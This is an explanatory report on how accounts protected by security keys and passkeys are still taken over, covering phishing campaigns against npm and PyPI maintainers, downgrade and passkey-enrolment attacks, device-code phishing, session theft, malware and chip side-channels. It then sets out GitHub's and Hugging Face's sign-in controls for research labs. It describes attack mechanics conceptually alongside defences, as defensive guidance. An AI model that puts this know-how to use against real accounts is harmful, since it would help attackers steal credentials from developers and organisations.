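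The attack did little damage compared with what the attackers' access allowed. The Stack reported that developers caught it within two hours and that it brought in less than $1,000, but people downloaded the altered versions more than 2.5 million times, according to JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history*. The attackers could have used the same access to steal credentials from the machines that installed the packages. Attackers had done this in August through nx, a development toolkit, whose altered code searched users' machines for GitHub and npm tokens and published them.

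The September campaign also caught a maintainer of DuckDB, a database program. Decipher's *Targeted attack compromises popular npm packages* (2025) quotes the project's account. The maintainer signed in on the fake site with a password and second factor, then reset his 2FA as the email had asked. The site passed everything on to npm, so the reset took effect and his profile and settings looked right. Meanwhile, the attackers created an access token and used it to publish malicious versions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59037* (2025) reports that four packages were affected and that the team noticed within four hours. The vulnerability database OSV cites npm statistics showing that nobody downloaded the malicious versions before the team marked them as unsafe.

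In its advisory in the GCVE database (2025), the DuckDB team wrote that the maintainer's browser hadn't filled in his login details automatically, which the team later recognised as a warning. Browsers normally offer a saved password only at the address where the user saved it, a check similar to the one they make for a security key. But if the browser doesn't offer the password, the user can still type it.

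Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told KrebsOnSecurity that npm's failure to require security keys or similar methods "should be considered negligence". SC Media's *Phishing campaign targets PyPI users to steal credentials* reported that a second wave of emails in September threatened to suspend accounts whose owners didn't respond. PyPI (2025) similarly acknowledged after this wave that the only quick way to halt such attacks completely was to require phishing-resistant 2FA. PyPI's *New Login Verification for TOTP-based Logins* (2025) describes a weaker safeguard that it has since added. Anyone who signs in with an app code from an unfamiliar device must also click a link in an email.

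### Why nobody can put a percentage on security keys

A company could measure the benefit of keys by giving them to a random half of its staff, leaving the rest with codes, and counting account takeovers in each group. None of the organisations above did this. Cloudflare and Twilio faced the same attackers, but they differed in more than their use of keys. Cloudflare had a security team on duty around the clock and trained its staff to report anything odd. A company that gives everyone a key probably cares more about security, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of keys by including the effects of its other security measures.

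Most of the evidence also comes from organisations with an interest in the result. Microsoft employees evaluated Microsoft's product, and Google employees wrote most of the 2019 paper. Cloudflare's account of the attack, *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), promotes products that Cloudflare sells. The FIDO Alliance, whose members include makers of security keys, republished it. The reports may still be accurate. Cloudflare admitted that three employees had fallen for the messages, and its log entries match the protocol's expected behaviour. But companies choose which incidents to describe, and a company whose keys had failed would have less reason to publish the details.

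The evidence that keys stop relay attacks is strong, but it gives no reliable figure for how much keys reduce account takeovers overall. Google's 2018 statement covers only reported or confirmed takeovers, so it leaves out any that went unnoticed. A record of no successful phishing also excludes attackers who didn't need a sign-in page.

Attacks on package maintainers continued in 2026, and not all of them used a fake sign-in page. In August, credential-stealing malware spread from one compromised GitHub account to hundreds of npm packages (Underhill, 2026, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*). In March, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a package on which 174,000 others depend. They were available for about three hours and installed software that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer (Datadog Security Labs, 2026, *Compromised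 axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). According to the lead maintainer, the attacker used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to get malware onto the maintainer's PC, and took the npm credentials from there (reprinted in Openwall, 2026).

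## How accounts protected by security keys are still taken over

Most known methods of taking over an account protected by a security key target a part of the system other than the key's signature, as in the axios attack.

| What gives way | What the attacker needs | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker sign-in method | A fake page, and an account that still accepts a code or password | Remove the weaker method |
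| Enrolment or recovery | Brief access to the account, or a help desk that believes a caller | Require an existing key before adding another |
| Approval of another device | A user who enters the attacker's code on the genuine site | Block this kind of sign-in for people who don't need it |
| The session | Malware that can read the browser's cookies | Short sessions, tied to one computer |
| The computer | Malware or a malicious browser extension | Company-managed computers, full checks by the server |
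| The passkey sync service | Malware on a synced computer, or the user's cloud account | Device-bound keys |
| The key's chip | The key itself and laboratory equipment | Replace the affected model |

### A weaker method on the same account

A relay site can't use a security key, but its operator controls what the victim sees. If the real account also accepts one-time codes, the operator can use a downgrade attack, in which the fake page leaves out the key option, or shows an error and asks for a code instead. Victims have little reason to be suspicious, since genuine sites also offer codes to people whose keys aren't working.

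In *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (2021), Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues tested whether a copy of Google's sign-in page could trick people who used a security key as their second factor into using another method instead. It fooled 55% of them, and the researchers thought another 35% might fall for it in practice. Among the 100 most popular websites, every one that supported keys also let users choose another method.

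Criminals have since adopted the technique. The Hacker News (2025) reported that phishing kits such as Tycoon prompt the victim to choose a less secure option instead of a passkey. Berladskyy and Aßmuth call this "passkey reduction" and rate it as easy to set up.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to hide the passkey option. Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) describes a phishing kit whose seller recorded a demonstration on a test Gmail account that already had a passkey. Google offered the passkey alongside the authenticator code, but the user typed the code, and the kit passed it on.

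The defence is to remove the weaker method. Google Workspace has an "Only security key" setting that accepts only security keys and passkeys. Büttner and Gruschka found that websites often add passkeys alongside passwords instead of replacing them, so a thief can still use the password. They advise such sites to keep asking for a second factor whenever someone signs in with a password.

### Registering the attacker's own key

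An attacker who gets into an account, even briefly, may be able to register their own passkey. The service then treats the attacker as a legitimate key holder, and changing the password doesn't remove the passkey.

The iAuthFlow kit, which starts at $10,000, automates this. It runs a browser on the attacker's server and relays the victim's typing into it, so Google signs in the attacker's browser. In the recorded demonstration, the kit saved a new passkey within six seconds of the sign-in, while the victim was looking at a page that said "Verification, Processing". The victim later changed the password, which ended the attacker's session, but the attacker clicked "Try another way" and used the new passkey to get back into the mailbox.

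This evidence comes from someone trying to sell the kit, and Abnormal AI did not reproduce the attack. Google may also ask for further proof of identity before it adds a passkey. But one would expect this result, because a passkey is a separate credential that stays on the account until someone deletes it.

Bordjiba (2026) reports in *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* that other attackers have been phoning employees since April 2026 to tell them they need to register a new passkey. The caller directs them to a copy of Microsoft's enrolment pages, at an address containing the word "passkey". An operator apparently enters the victim's password on the real site, sees which second factor Microsoft requests, and sends the victim a matching page, which might ask for a texted code or an app code, or show a number to enter on the phone. The fake site then keeps the victim busy with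 invented tasks, such as writing down a recovery phrase, while the attacker probably registers a passkey. The victim is already expecting the genuine email that Microsoft sends about a new passkey.

Bordjiba, who works for the identity provider Okta, inferred much of this from the kit's code, and Okta hadn't directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes similar lures that succeeded. The attackers used MFA settings to keep their access, then read email and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The pretext is believable because many companies really are asking staff to enrol. Since May 2026, Microsoft's customers have been able to prompt users to register a passkey as they sign in. A company is therefore particularly exposed to this trick while it is switching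 to strict MFA.

A company can make it harder for an attacker to enrol a key by requiring an existing key before an account accepts another, and by allowing enrolment only from computers the company manages. Attestation also lets the company refuse a passkey that exists only in an attacker's software, although an attacker could buy a key of an approved model. After a break-in, somebody has to delete unfamiliar passkeys, mail-forwarding rules and connected apps, as well as reset the password and end all sessions, before returning the account to its owner.

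New employees and those who have lost all their keys can't use an existing key to register another. They need another way in, usually through the help desk, which an attacker can also call. The protection a strict policy gives therefore depends on how well the company checks identity before replacing a lost key. In a 2025 lawsuit, Clorox alleged that its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, had reset passwords and MFA for a caller without verifying the caller's identity. Cognizant denied responsibility for the cyberattack that followed.

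Administrators' accounts need particular care. Grafnetter (2026) warns in *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks* that an attacker who controls one can sometimes register a passkey for another user with even greater access.

### Approving another device

Hugging Face's command-line login uses device-code sign-in, in which the user approves a short code in her browser. The method suits devices and programs that can't easily display a sign-in page, and it assumes that the person who approves the code also started the sign-in.

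In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a sign-in on their own machine and sends the resulting code to a victim under a plausible pretext, such as a meeting invitation. The victim opens the real website, touches her security key and enters the code. The key's checks all succeed because the browser reports the correct address. The service then issues an access token to the attacker's machine, because that machine requested the code. Strict MFA doesn't prevent this, because the victim did sign in with a phishing-resistant method.

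*Phishing-as-a-Service Kits* (Arslan, 2026) describes two kits, EvilTokens and Kali365, that abuse Microsoft's version of this process, and reports a 1,380% surge. A percentage that large can come from a small starting number, but the existence of ready-made kits suggests that attackers no longer need much skill.

Signing in on a computer with a passkey stored on a phone looks similar to device-code sign-in but is much harder to abuse. The user scans a QR code on the computer, and the phone connects to it over Bluetooth, which normally proves that the two are close together. Researchers have hijacked this process by showing the QR code on a phishing page, but Berladskyy and Aßmuth note that the attacker still has to be within Bluetooth range. Device-code sign-in does not check distance, so the attacker can be in another country.

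An identity provider can block device-code sign-in for people who don't need it, but machine-learning researchers often need it because they work on remote servers without a browser. They can protect themselves by approving a code only if they have just started a login. This rule is harder to follow when an AI agent starts logins for a researcher and gives her codes to approve.

### Stealing the session

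A session cookie works without the key, so malware that copies the cookie lets an attacker continue the session from another computer. This happened in December 2022 at CircleCI, a company that runs automated jobs for software developers. According to its incident report, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a session that the engineer had opened with 2FA. The attacker used the session from a remote location to reach production systems and copy customers' secrets. The theft would also have worked if the engineer had signed in with a security key.

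Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie remains useful. But NIST's top assurance level still allows sessions of up to 12 hours, and iAuthFlow needed only six seconds to register a permanent passkey. The most sensitive actions, such as adding a key or creating an access token, should therefore require the user to touch the security key again, even during a session.

Another defence is to tie the session to one computer. In Google's design, Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a key pair at sign-in and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. The website issues cookies that expire quickly, and the browser has to sign a challenge with that key to renew them. A thief who copies a cookie to another machine can't renew it. Google announced the design in 2024 and opened a test version in July 2025 to Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows. Both the browser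 and the website have to support it.

Tying sessions to a computer doesn't stop malware that stays on that computer, because it can keep using the victim's browser. It also doesn't stop a relay attack, because the website would tie the session to the attacker's computer.

### An infected computer

Most security keys have no screen, so the owner can't see what she is approving. Malware can wait until she expects to use her key, then cover a different request with a familiar-looking window. Grafnetter cites a 2024 experiment in which about 95% of participants approved a sign-in to a different service from the one they thought they were using. The malware didn't need administrator rights, but the user had to touch the key.

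Browser extensions can interfere in a similar way. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which a malicious extension intercepted a passkey registration and substituted an attacker-generated key pair. At later sign-ins, the extension signed the website's challenges with the attacker's private key, so the user noticed nothing wrong. The attacker also received a copy of the private key and could sign in from elsewhere.

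Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, built an experimental version of Firefox that gives the website and the security key a private channel, which extensions and scripts on the page can't read. Existing keys would work unchanged, and a website would need to change only two or three lines of code, but browser makers would have to adopt the design. Until then, companies can block extensions they haven't approved.

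An attacker may also find a usable signature on the computer. Grafnetter found that Windows 11 wrote complete sign-in responses from security keys to an event log that ordinary users could read, sometimes from another machine. Microsoft's Entra ID did not enforce the rule that each challenge works only once, so an attacker could resend a logged response and sign in as the victim, even if the victim's company required phishing-resistant MFA. Microsoft had omitted some of the WebAuthn standard's 25 steps for checking a sign-in. Grafnetter published the findings in July 2026 and noted that Microsoft might already have deployed fixes.

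In April 2026, Berladskyy and Aßmuth built two attacks to find out how much work it takes to defeat FIDO2. For one, they altered the source code of KeePassXC, a password manager that stores passkeys on the user's computer, so that it always used a key pair they already knew. After the victim registered a passkey with Google, the researchers could sign in to the victim's account. The attacker has to replace the program before the victim registers the passkey. This version was crude and could make only one passkey per website. A hardware key isn't vulnerable to this attack because it generates its own key pairs.

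In their other attack, the researchers installed their own certificate authority in the victim's copy of Firefox, so that the browser would trust a fake certificate for linear.app, a project-management site. From the same local network, they then redirected the victim's traffic to their own server. They requested a challenge from the real site, the victim approved it with her passkey, and they used the signature to sign in. The test used a passkey in the password manager Bitwarden, but a hardware key would presumably have signed too, because the browser treated the fake site as the real address. The attacker needed prior access to the victim's computer, and had to be on the same network and know which site to copy. The researchers also carried out every step by hand.

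Both attacks worked, but they took enough effort that Berladskyy and Aßmuth concluded phishing resistance largely holds. Every attack in their review that obtained or misused a passkey's signature required malware, some other access to the victim's computer, or physical proximity. But they rated two methods of account takeover as easy: the downgrade, and registering the attacker's own passkey after stealing the password. Both need only a phishing page and an account that accepts a password, as many accounts with passkeys still do.

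### Synced and device-bound passkeys

Büttner and Gruschka compared device-bound and synced passkeys against a standard list of 25 benefits, 11 of them related to security. They judged that device-bound passkeys provided all 11 and that synced passkeys fell short on two, because malware on the device might read the private key from memory and the user has to trust the sync provider. These are assessments of how the designs should behave, not measurements.

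Some sync providers also let users share or export passkeys. Sharing is hard to undo because the recipient may copy the passkey before the owner withdraws access. A company whose staff share a passkey for its publishing account should therefore replace it whenever someone with access leaves.

Phishers target password managers because one vault can hold the credentials for many accounts. Datadog Security Labs followed a phishing kit called 1Phish through four versions between September 2025 and February 2026, as it grew from about 258 lines of code to roughly 800. The kit sent fake "Watchtower" alerts that imitated 1Password's breach warnings, and its pages asked for the secrets that unlock the vault.

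Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in August 2026 what malware could do with passkeys synced by Google. Its paper, *Pass the Passkey*, covers Chrome on Windows computers with a security chip. Google encrypts each user's private keys with a master key. When the user signs in to a website, Chrome sends a request to the cloud authenticator, a protected service in Google's cloud that decrypts the passkey and produces the signature. The computer proves its identity to this service with a key that only its own security chip can use. Malware shouldn't be able to steal the passkeys, because the private keys aren't available on the computer.

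Unit 42 found three ways around this design. All of them require malware on the victim's computer, but none requires administrator rights.

| Attack | What it needs besides malware | What the attacker gains | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-ta-key | A website that doesn't insist on a PIN or fingerprint | Sign-ins while the malware is running | The website checks the user-verification flag |
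| Silver Pass-ta-key | The victim sets up passkeys in Chrome again | Sign-ins from the attacker's own computer, even where a site insists on a PIN or fingerprint | Registering the victim's computer again |
| Golden Pass-ta-key | The same new set-up, plus access to Chrome's memory | Copies of all the victim's synced private keys, including future ones | Nothing the user can do, as Google offers no way to change the master key |

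The simplest attack works because the security chip will sign for any program running as the user, without a PIN or fingerprint. Malware can identify itself to Google's service as the victim's computer and obtain a valid signature. The user-verification flag in the signed data stays off, however, so a website that checks the flag can tell that nobody entered a PIN. GitHub rejected the attempt, but eBay accepted it despite having asked for user verification. eBay corrected the error after the researchers reported it.

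In the silver and golden attacks, the malware forces Chrome to register the computer with Google again. The victim sees an unexpected request for a recovery PIN and enters it. Google's service then accepts a new key for user verification without checking that it comes from genuine hardware, so the attacker can supply their own. From then on, the service treats the attacker's requests as if the victim had entered a PIN or scanned a fingerprint. During registration, the master key also passes through Chrome's memory, where malware can read it. After the researchers reported the problem, Google removed the master key from Chrome's logs, but it still sends the key to the computer.

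A separate hardware key isn't exposed to any of the three attacks, because Google's service never holds its private key. Malware on the computer can still steal the session or trick the user into touching the key, but it can't steal a credential that keeps working after the malware is removed. Grafnetter recommends device-bound passkeys with attestation for high-value accounts and encourages everyone else to adopt passkeys of either kind.

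Device-bound keys are less convenient and also create a security risk. More people will need the help desk to let them back in after losing a key, which gives attackers more genuine requests to imitate.

### The key's chip

An attacker who has physical possession of a security key can try to extract its private key by measuring the chip while it signs. In 2021, the French security company NinjaLab recovered a private key from a Google Titan security key this way. In September 2024, it disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in code that the chipmaker Infineon supplied to other manufacturers. One step in the signature calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on a secret number. By recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions, NinjaLab could work out that number and then the private key. The flaw affected YubiKey 5 security keys with firmware older than version 5.7, among other products.

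The EUCLEAK attack required physical possession of the key, about $11,000 in equipment and considerable expertise. NinjaLab had to open the key's casing to take the measurements. An attacker would also need the owner's password or PIN, and would have to return the key before the owner noticed and cancelled it. NinjaLab advised people to keep using the affected keys, because signing in without one is more dangerous. The attack matters mainly to people a well-funded group might target, which could include someone with access to a leading model's weights.

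Yubico couldn't fix the YubiKeys it had already sold, because their firmware can't be updated. Yubico designs them this way so that malware can't install an altered version. Customers who wanted the corrected firmware had to buy new keys and register them with every account.

### Signature algorithms and quantum computers

Passkeys use standard signature algorithms, chiefly ECDSA (the most common on security keys), Ed25519 and RSA. Each depends on a mathematical problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve, which would let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. Post-quantum algorithms depend on problems that researchers believe a quantum computer couldn't solve efficiently.

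Researchers have shown that security keys can use post-quantum algorithms. In 2023, Bindel, Cremers and Zhao published a security analysis of a post-quantum version of FIDO2, and Google released experimental firmware that combined ECDSA with Dilithium, a scheme that NIST later standardised as ML-DSA. Dilithium is hard to fit on a small chip. A typical ECDSA signature takes up about 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420. Google got its version to run in 20 kilobytes of memory. For ordinary use, the key, the browser and the website would all have to support the new algorithm, and owners of keys with fixed firmware would again have to replace them.

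In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms, so the statement doesn't establish whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA or any other algorithm used in security keys. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

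This is no reason to stop using a security key, especially as one-time codes remain far easier to steal. If someone found a practical way to calculate ECDSA private keys from public ones, a thief who copied a website's stored public keys could sign in as its users. Recordings of past sign-ins would be less of a worry, because a sign-in signature is useless once the website stops accepting its challenge, whereas a spy can store encrypted messages and decrypt them years later. Owners therefore have until an attack becomes practical to replace their keys. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

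## Signing in to GitHub and Hugging Face

GitHub and Hugging Face both accept security keys and passkeys, but neither documents a setting that lets an organisation require them. A lab that wants strict MFA on either site has to enforce it through its own identity provider, which doesn't control every account with access to the lab's work.

### What GitHub requires of contributors

GitHub (2019) began accepting WebAuthn security keys as a second factor in August 2019. GitHub (2023) added passkeys, which replace both the password and the second factor because GitHub requires a fingerprint, face or PIN each time someone uses one. A security key that checks only for a touch still requires a password.

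Since March 2023, GitHub has required 2FA from people who contribute code. According to GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication*, it selects users based on criteria such as having published a release or owning an organisation that contains repositories. Selected users have 45 days to set up 2FA, plus a week's grace. After that, GitHub blocks them from the website until they set it up, but leaves their existing access tokens working because automated jobs depend on them.

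Any of GitHub's 2FA methods satisfies this requirement, including text messages, but a code sent by email does not. Anyone who controls the inbox can already reset the password, so the password and the inbox amount to a single factor.

GitHub recommends an authenticator app as the primary method and a passkey or security key as the backup, because people easily lose keys and passkeys don't yet sync across a wide enough range of devices. It plans to accept passkeys as a primary method once syncing is more common. This advice makes sense for a site that has to deal with locked-out users, but it doesn't address phishing.

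According to GitHub's *Configuring two-factor authentication*, users must set up app codes or text messages before they can add any other 2FA method. A relay attack defeats both of these initial methods.

| Method | Can a user set it up first? | Does GitHub class it as "secure"? | Does it stop a relay attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | Yes | No | No |
| Authenticator app | Yes | Yes | No |
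| GitHub Mobile | No | Yes | No |
| Security key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passkey | No | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who protects her GitHub account with a password and a security key therefore also has a working code, so a fake page can use the downgrade attack against her. GitHub describes the code as a safety net for people who lose their keys.

GitHub Mobile, the company's phone app, is not phishing-resistant, even though it uses public-key cryptography. A relay attack gets past it, as it does with any other push prompt.

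### The "secure methods" rule

The owner of a GitHub organisation can require 2FA from members, billing managers and outside collaborators, who can access particular repositories without being members. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA management for orgs and enterprises* (2024) announced a stricter option that allows only "secure" methods. GitHub's *Requiring two-factor authentication in your organization* lists these as passkeys, security keys, authenticator apps and GitHub Mobile.

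The rule treats text messages as a strict policy should, because GitHub blocks any member who still has them registered, even one who also has a security key. GitHub could block app codes in the same way, but it would first have to let people set up 2FA without them. Currently, members can't start with a security key and, under the stricter option, may not keep text messages. They therefore all end up with an authenticator app, and a relay attack can work on any of them.

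When an owner switches the rule on, members and billing managers who don't comply stay in the organisation and keep using up paid seats, but can't open its repositories until they fix their settings. GitHub removes outside collaborators who don't comply, and they lose their forks (personal copies) of the organisation's private repositories. An owner can restore the old access of collaborators who set up 2FA within three months. GitHub advises giving everyone at least a week's notice and checking beforehand who would fail.

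Many projects have a bot account, an ordinary GitHub account that a program uses for tasks such as posting test results. If the bot is an outside collaborator without 2FA, GitHub removes it along with the people without 2FA, and its work stops. A program can't touch a security key, so GitHub suggests using app codes for the bot and keeping the secret that generates them in shared credential storage. Anyone who can open that storage can generate the bot's codes. Turning on 2FA doesn't affect the bot's existing tokens.

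### Requiring a key through the identity provider

With GitHub's enterprise product, a company can connect an organisation to its identity provider using SAML, a standard that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. GitHub then sends users to the identity provider before showing them the organisation's resources, according to Microsoft's *User authentication*. If the identity provider accepts only security keys, nobody can get through this step with a code. An owner who makes single sign-on compulsory can expect GitHub to remove members who haven't complied, a harsher penalty than the 2FA rule imposes.

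The researcher still has her own GitHub account with its own password and app code. Microsoft's *User identity and access management* notes that people who log in to GitHub can see which enterprises they belong to but must authenticate again through the identity provider to reach repository data. An attacker who captures her password and code in a relay attack gets into her GitHub account but is asked for a security key when trying to open the lab's private code. The attacker can still change her profile and settings and reach any repositories she owns personally, so GitHub requires her to set up its own 2FA even if her employer's SSO already requires a second factor.

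Outside collaborators are a larger gap, because GitHub doesn't apply SAML sign-on to them. A lab that works with a university group can give the researchers accounts at its identity provider and make them organization members, or it can accept that some people who read its private code sign in with codes from an authenticator app.

*Two-Factor Authentication Should Be Enforced For The Enterprise*, from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, recommends turning on GitHub's 2FA requirement even where SSO manages the users, because somebody might create a user without MFA, deliberately or by accident.

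A company can close most of these gaps with managed users, which are GitHub accounts that the company creates and controls. They have no GitHub password, so neither GitHub's compulsory 2FA nor the organisation's 2FA rule applies to them, and the identity provider handles all of their sign-in checks. If the provider requires a security key, managed users have no code that a fake sign-in page could collect. The exception is the "setup user", which an administrator uses to configure the enterprise. It has its own GitHub credentials and needs separate protection.

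Managed accounts can't contribute to public projects outside the company's enterprise. Researchers who publish open-source code therefore also tend to need a personal account, which the lab's sign-in policy doesn't cover.

Managed accounts can also make a stolen session harder to use. For companies that connect through OpenID Connect, another sign-on standard, GitHub can check a user's network address against the identity provider's rules. These checks originally covered access tokens and SSH keys. GitHub's *EMU OIDC CAP support is now enhanced to protect web sessions* (2024) describes a preview that extended them to browser sessions. If the rules allow only the company's network, a thief can't use a stolen session cookie from outside it.

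### Confirming sensitive actions

GitHub asks signed-in users to authenticate again before certain actions, such as adding an SSH key, creating a personal access token, viewing recovery codes or changing an organisation's 2FA rule. Doing so puts them in what GitHub calls sudo mode, named after a Unix command that briefly grants administrator rights. According to GitHub's *Sudo mode*, as it stood in November 2026, this mode ends after two hours without a sensitive action.

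A user can confirm with a passkey or a security key, but a password is enough. The check therefore helps against a thief who has copied only a session cookie, provided the session isn't already in sudo mode. It does little against a relay attack, because the fake page has already collected the password and the attacker can type it again to create a token or add an SSH key.

Managed users have no credentials on GitHub, so GitHub doesn't show them the sudo mode prompt. An intruder in a managed user's session can therefore carry out these actions without authenticating again. GitHub's *Sudo mode now applies to the administrator account* (2023) announced the prompt for the setup user, but the change did not extend to other managed users.

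As of November 2026, GitHub was testing a remedy called Proof of Presence in a public preview that worked only with Microsoft Entra ID. Before a protected action, the feature sends the user back to the company's identity provider to authenticate again. A company whose identity provider accepts only security keys could then require users to touch their key each time they create a token.

### SSH keys held on a security key

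Programmers often send code to GitHub over SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for secure connections to remote computers. SSH uses its own key pairs, separate from the browser sign-in. The user gives GitHub the public key and normally keeps the private key in a file on her laptop. An attacker who uses malware to copy this file, and the passphrase if she set one, can read and change her repositories from any computer, because GitHub does not require a second factor for SSH connections.

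A security key can hold the SSH private key instead. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, has supported this since 2020, and GitHub has accepted such keys since 2021. The researcher creates one with a single command:

```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk
```

The letters "sk" stand for security key. She touches the device, and the program writes two files. One contains the public key, which she adds to her GitHub account. The other looks like an ordinary private key file but contains only a reference that the security key needs to find or rebuild the real private key, so a thief who copies the file can't use it without the device. Each time she fetches or sends code, she must touch the security key before it signs, and she can choose to make it require a PIN too.

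Signatures from hardware-backed SSH keys resist impostors at least as well as WebAuthn does, because SSH uses channel binding, which browsers abandoned. Ordinary SSH keys also have this protection, so the benefit of hardware is that nobody can copy the private key.

The drawback is that the user must touch the security key for every push. A researcher who pushes code a few times a day will hardly notice, but an AI agent that pushes for her every few minutes would need her to touch the key each time. She may well give the agent an ordinary key file instead.

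GitHub's "secure methods" rule covers 2FA but not SSH keys, so a member can comply and still keep a plain private key file on a laptop. According to GitHub's *About policies for security settings in your enterprise*, enterprises can require SSH certificates, which partly addresses this. In each certificate, the company's own certificate authority vouches for a key and names the GitHub user it belongs to. The company decides which keys to certify, so in principle it could refuse any that aren't on hardware, and issue certificates that last only a day.

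### What a signed commit proves

Signing in shows GitHub who is sending a change, but Git records who made the change separately. Each commit, or saved change, names an author and a committer. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) notes that both are "just strings" supplied by the sender's computer. Somebody who takes over a junior account with write access can therefore send a commit that appears to come from the lead maintainer, and a hurried reviewer may approve it with little scrutiny.

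A signed commit makes that forgery detectable. Git signs a block of text that contains the names, the message, a hash representing every file in the project, and the hash of the previous commit. If anyone later changes a file or a name, the signature no longer matches. GitHub displays a "Verified" label if the signature matches a public key registered to the committer's account. Git stores the signature in the commit, so someone who copies the repository to another server years later can still check it, whereas the sign-in leaves no trace in the repository.

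Git can sign commits with an SSH key, including one on a security key, so that every commit needs a touch. Malware on the laptop then can't sign commits in the background, although it may be able to replace the commit the developer means to sign with a different one.

The "Verified" label is weaker evidence than the signature. An intruder who gets into the researcher's account and has her password can register a new signing key, and GitHub will label the intruder's commits as verified. GitHub also uses its own key to sign changes made in its web editor, so a stolen browser session may be enough to produce a verified commit. A lab that wants proof that a researcher touched her security key should check signatures against its own list of researchers' public keys instead of relying on the label.

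GitHub's push attribution, announced in October 2026, addresses forged author names without requiring signed commits. GitHub now records the authenticated user who pushed each commit and shows that user next to the claimed author. A new rule can also block a commit if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the user pushing it. Researchers don't have to do anything extra, but the check depends on secure sign-in, because an attacker who pushes a commit from the maintainer's real account passes it. The feature was in a limited preview for enterprise customers.

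Signed commits can protect models as well as code. Hugging Face repositories use Git, and the site verifies commits signed with the program GPG. Weight files are too large for Git to store directly, so the commit instead contains a small pointer file for each one, with the weight file's hash. A signature on the commit therefore also covers the weights. People who upload a model through Hugging Face's Python library don't get this protection, because the server creates the commit.

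### Hugging Face's methods and organisation rules

In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* described only one second factor, a code from an authenticator app. The site required this code at every login and every 30 days. Users had been requesting passkeys for years, and that December juhoinkinen (2025) was still pressing another member for an answer in *Passkey authentication* on the company's forum.

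Hugging Face has since added passkeys. By mid-November 2026, its *Changelog* had an undated entry on the option to sign in with a fingerprint, face, screen lock or security key instead of a password. The entry was near the top of the list, which runs from newest to oldest. The *Changelog* (2026) has five entries for the month to 30 June, none of them about passkeys. At that pace, the feature probably arrived in October or November 2026.

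A passkey can also serve as a second factor on Hugging Face, "alongside your authenticator app". That wording suggests the app stays enabled on the account. If so, Hugging Face users are as vulnerable to the downgrade attack as GitHub users.

Administrators have less control on Hugging Face than on GitHub. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists a setting, available to organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans, that requires every member to enable 2FA, but it doesn't mention any way to choose which methods are allowed. That description dates from April 2026, when an app code was probably still the only option, and the passkey announcement doesn't mention any new control for administrators. A member with only an app code therefore presumably still complies.

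Hugging Face also offers single sign-on to organisations on its paid plans. In the basic version, staff keep their own Hugging Face accounts and sign in through the organisation's identity provider to reach the organisation's resources. On the most expensive plan, the identity provider can replace the Hugging Face login, much as it does for GitHub's managed users. In both cases, the organisation can set its identity provider to require a security key, and this seems to be the only way to require one.

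Automated jobs have been easier to manage since June 2026, when Hugging Face introduced service accounts for Enterprise organisations. These accounts belong to the organisation and get access only through fine-grained tokens, so automated jobs don't need a second factor.

It is less clear whether Hugging Face accepts SSH keys held on a security key. A forum thread from October 2023 is titled "-sk ssh keys not supported?". A researcher can check by trying to add one. If the site refuses it, any SSH key she uses for Hugging Face has to be an ordinary file, and she may be better off not registering one.

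### Recovering an account with a token

Hugging Face gives users a set of recovery codes when they turn on 2FA, in case they lose every second factor. Each code works once, in place of an app code on the normal sign-in page.

If she has lost the codes and forgotten her password too, she can write to Hugging Face's support staff. In the September 2025 documentation, Hugging Face asked such users to verify their identity with a "recovery authentication factor", such as an SSH key or a personal access token. Both are often stored as files on a laptop, where malware looks for them. A stolen token normally gives limited access that ends when the owner revokes it. If support staff accepted the same token as proof of identity, the thief could take over the whole account without the owner's security key. The staff may make further checks that Hugging Face doesn't publish.

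For account recovery, GitHub similarly accepts an SSH key, an access token or a device that has signed in before. It recognises the device by a cookie, so it advises users not to clear their cookies daily, which would leave them without a verified device. Malware that steals a browser's cookies could presumably take this one too, but recovery also requires the account's password and access to its email, so the token or cookie isn't enough by itself.

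### Other hosts and registries

GitHub owns npm, the JavaScript registry, and has been stricter there than on its own site, where it recommended app codes as the primary method while phasing them out on npm. After attackers phished npm maintainers in September 2025, GitHub announced that it would move maintainers from app codes to FIDO methods, and the following month it stopped letting them set up new app codes. Maintainers who already had app codes could keep using them for the time being. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes further changes that GitHub made in the months before July 2026.

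PyPI, the Python package registry, still supports codes from authenticator apps, but users can register a security key without setting up an app. A maintainer who registers only a key has no codes that can be phished except the recovery codes.

GitLab, a competitor of GitHub that many companies run on their own servers, added passkeys on 25 February 2026. Passkeys become the default second factor for anyone who already uses 2FA (GitLab, 2026). GitLab's *Passkeys* tells users to keep a backup method, which they can use with their password if they can't use their passkey. Administrators can turn off passkey sign-in for a group or a whole server.

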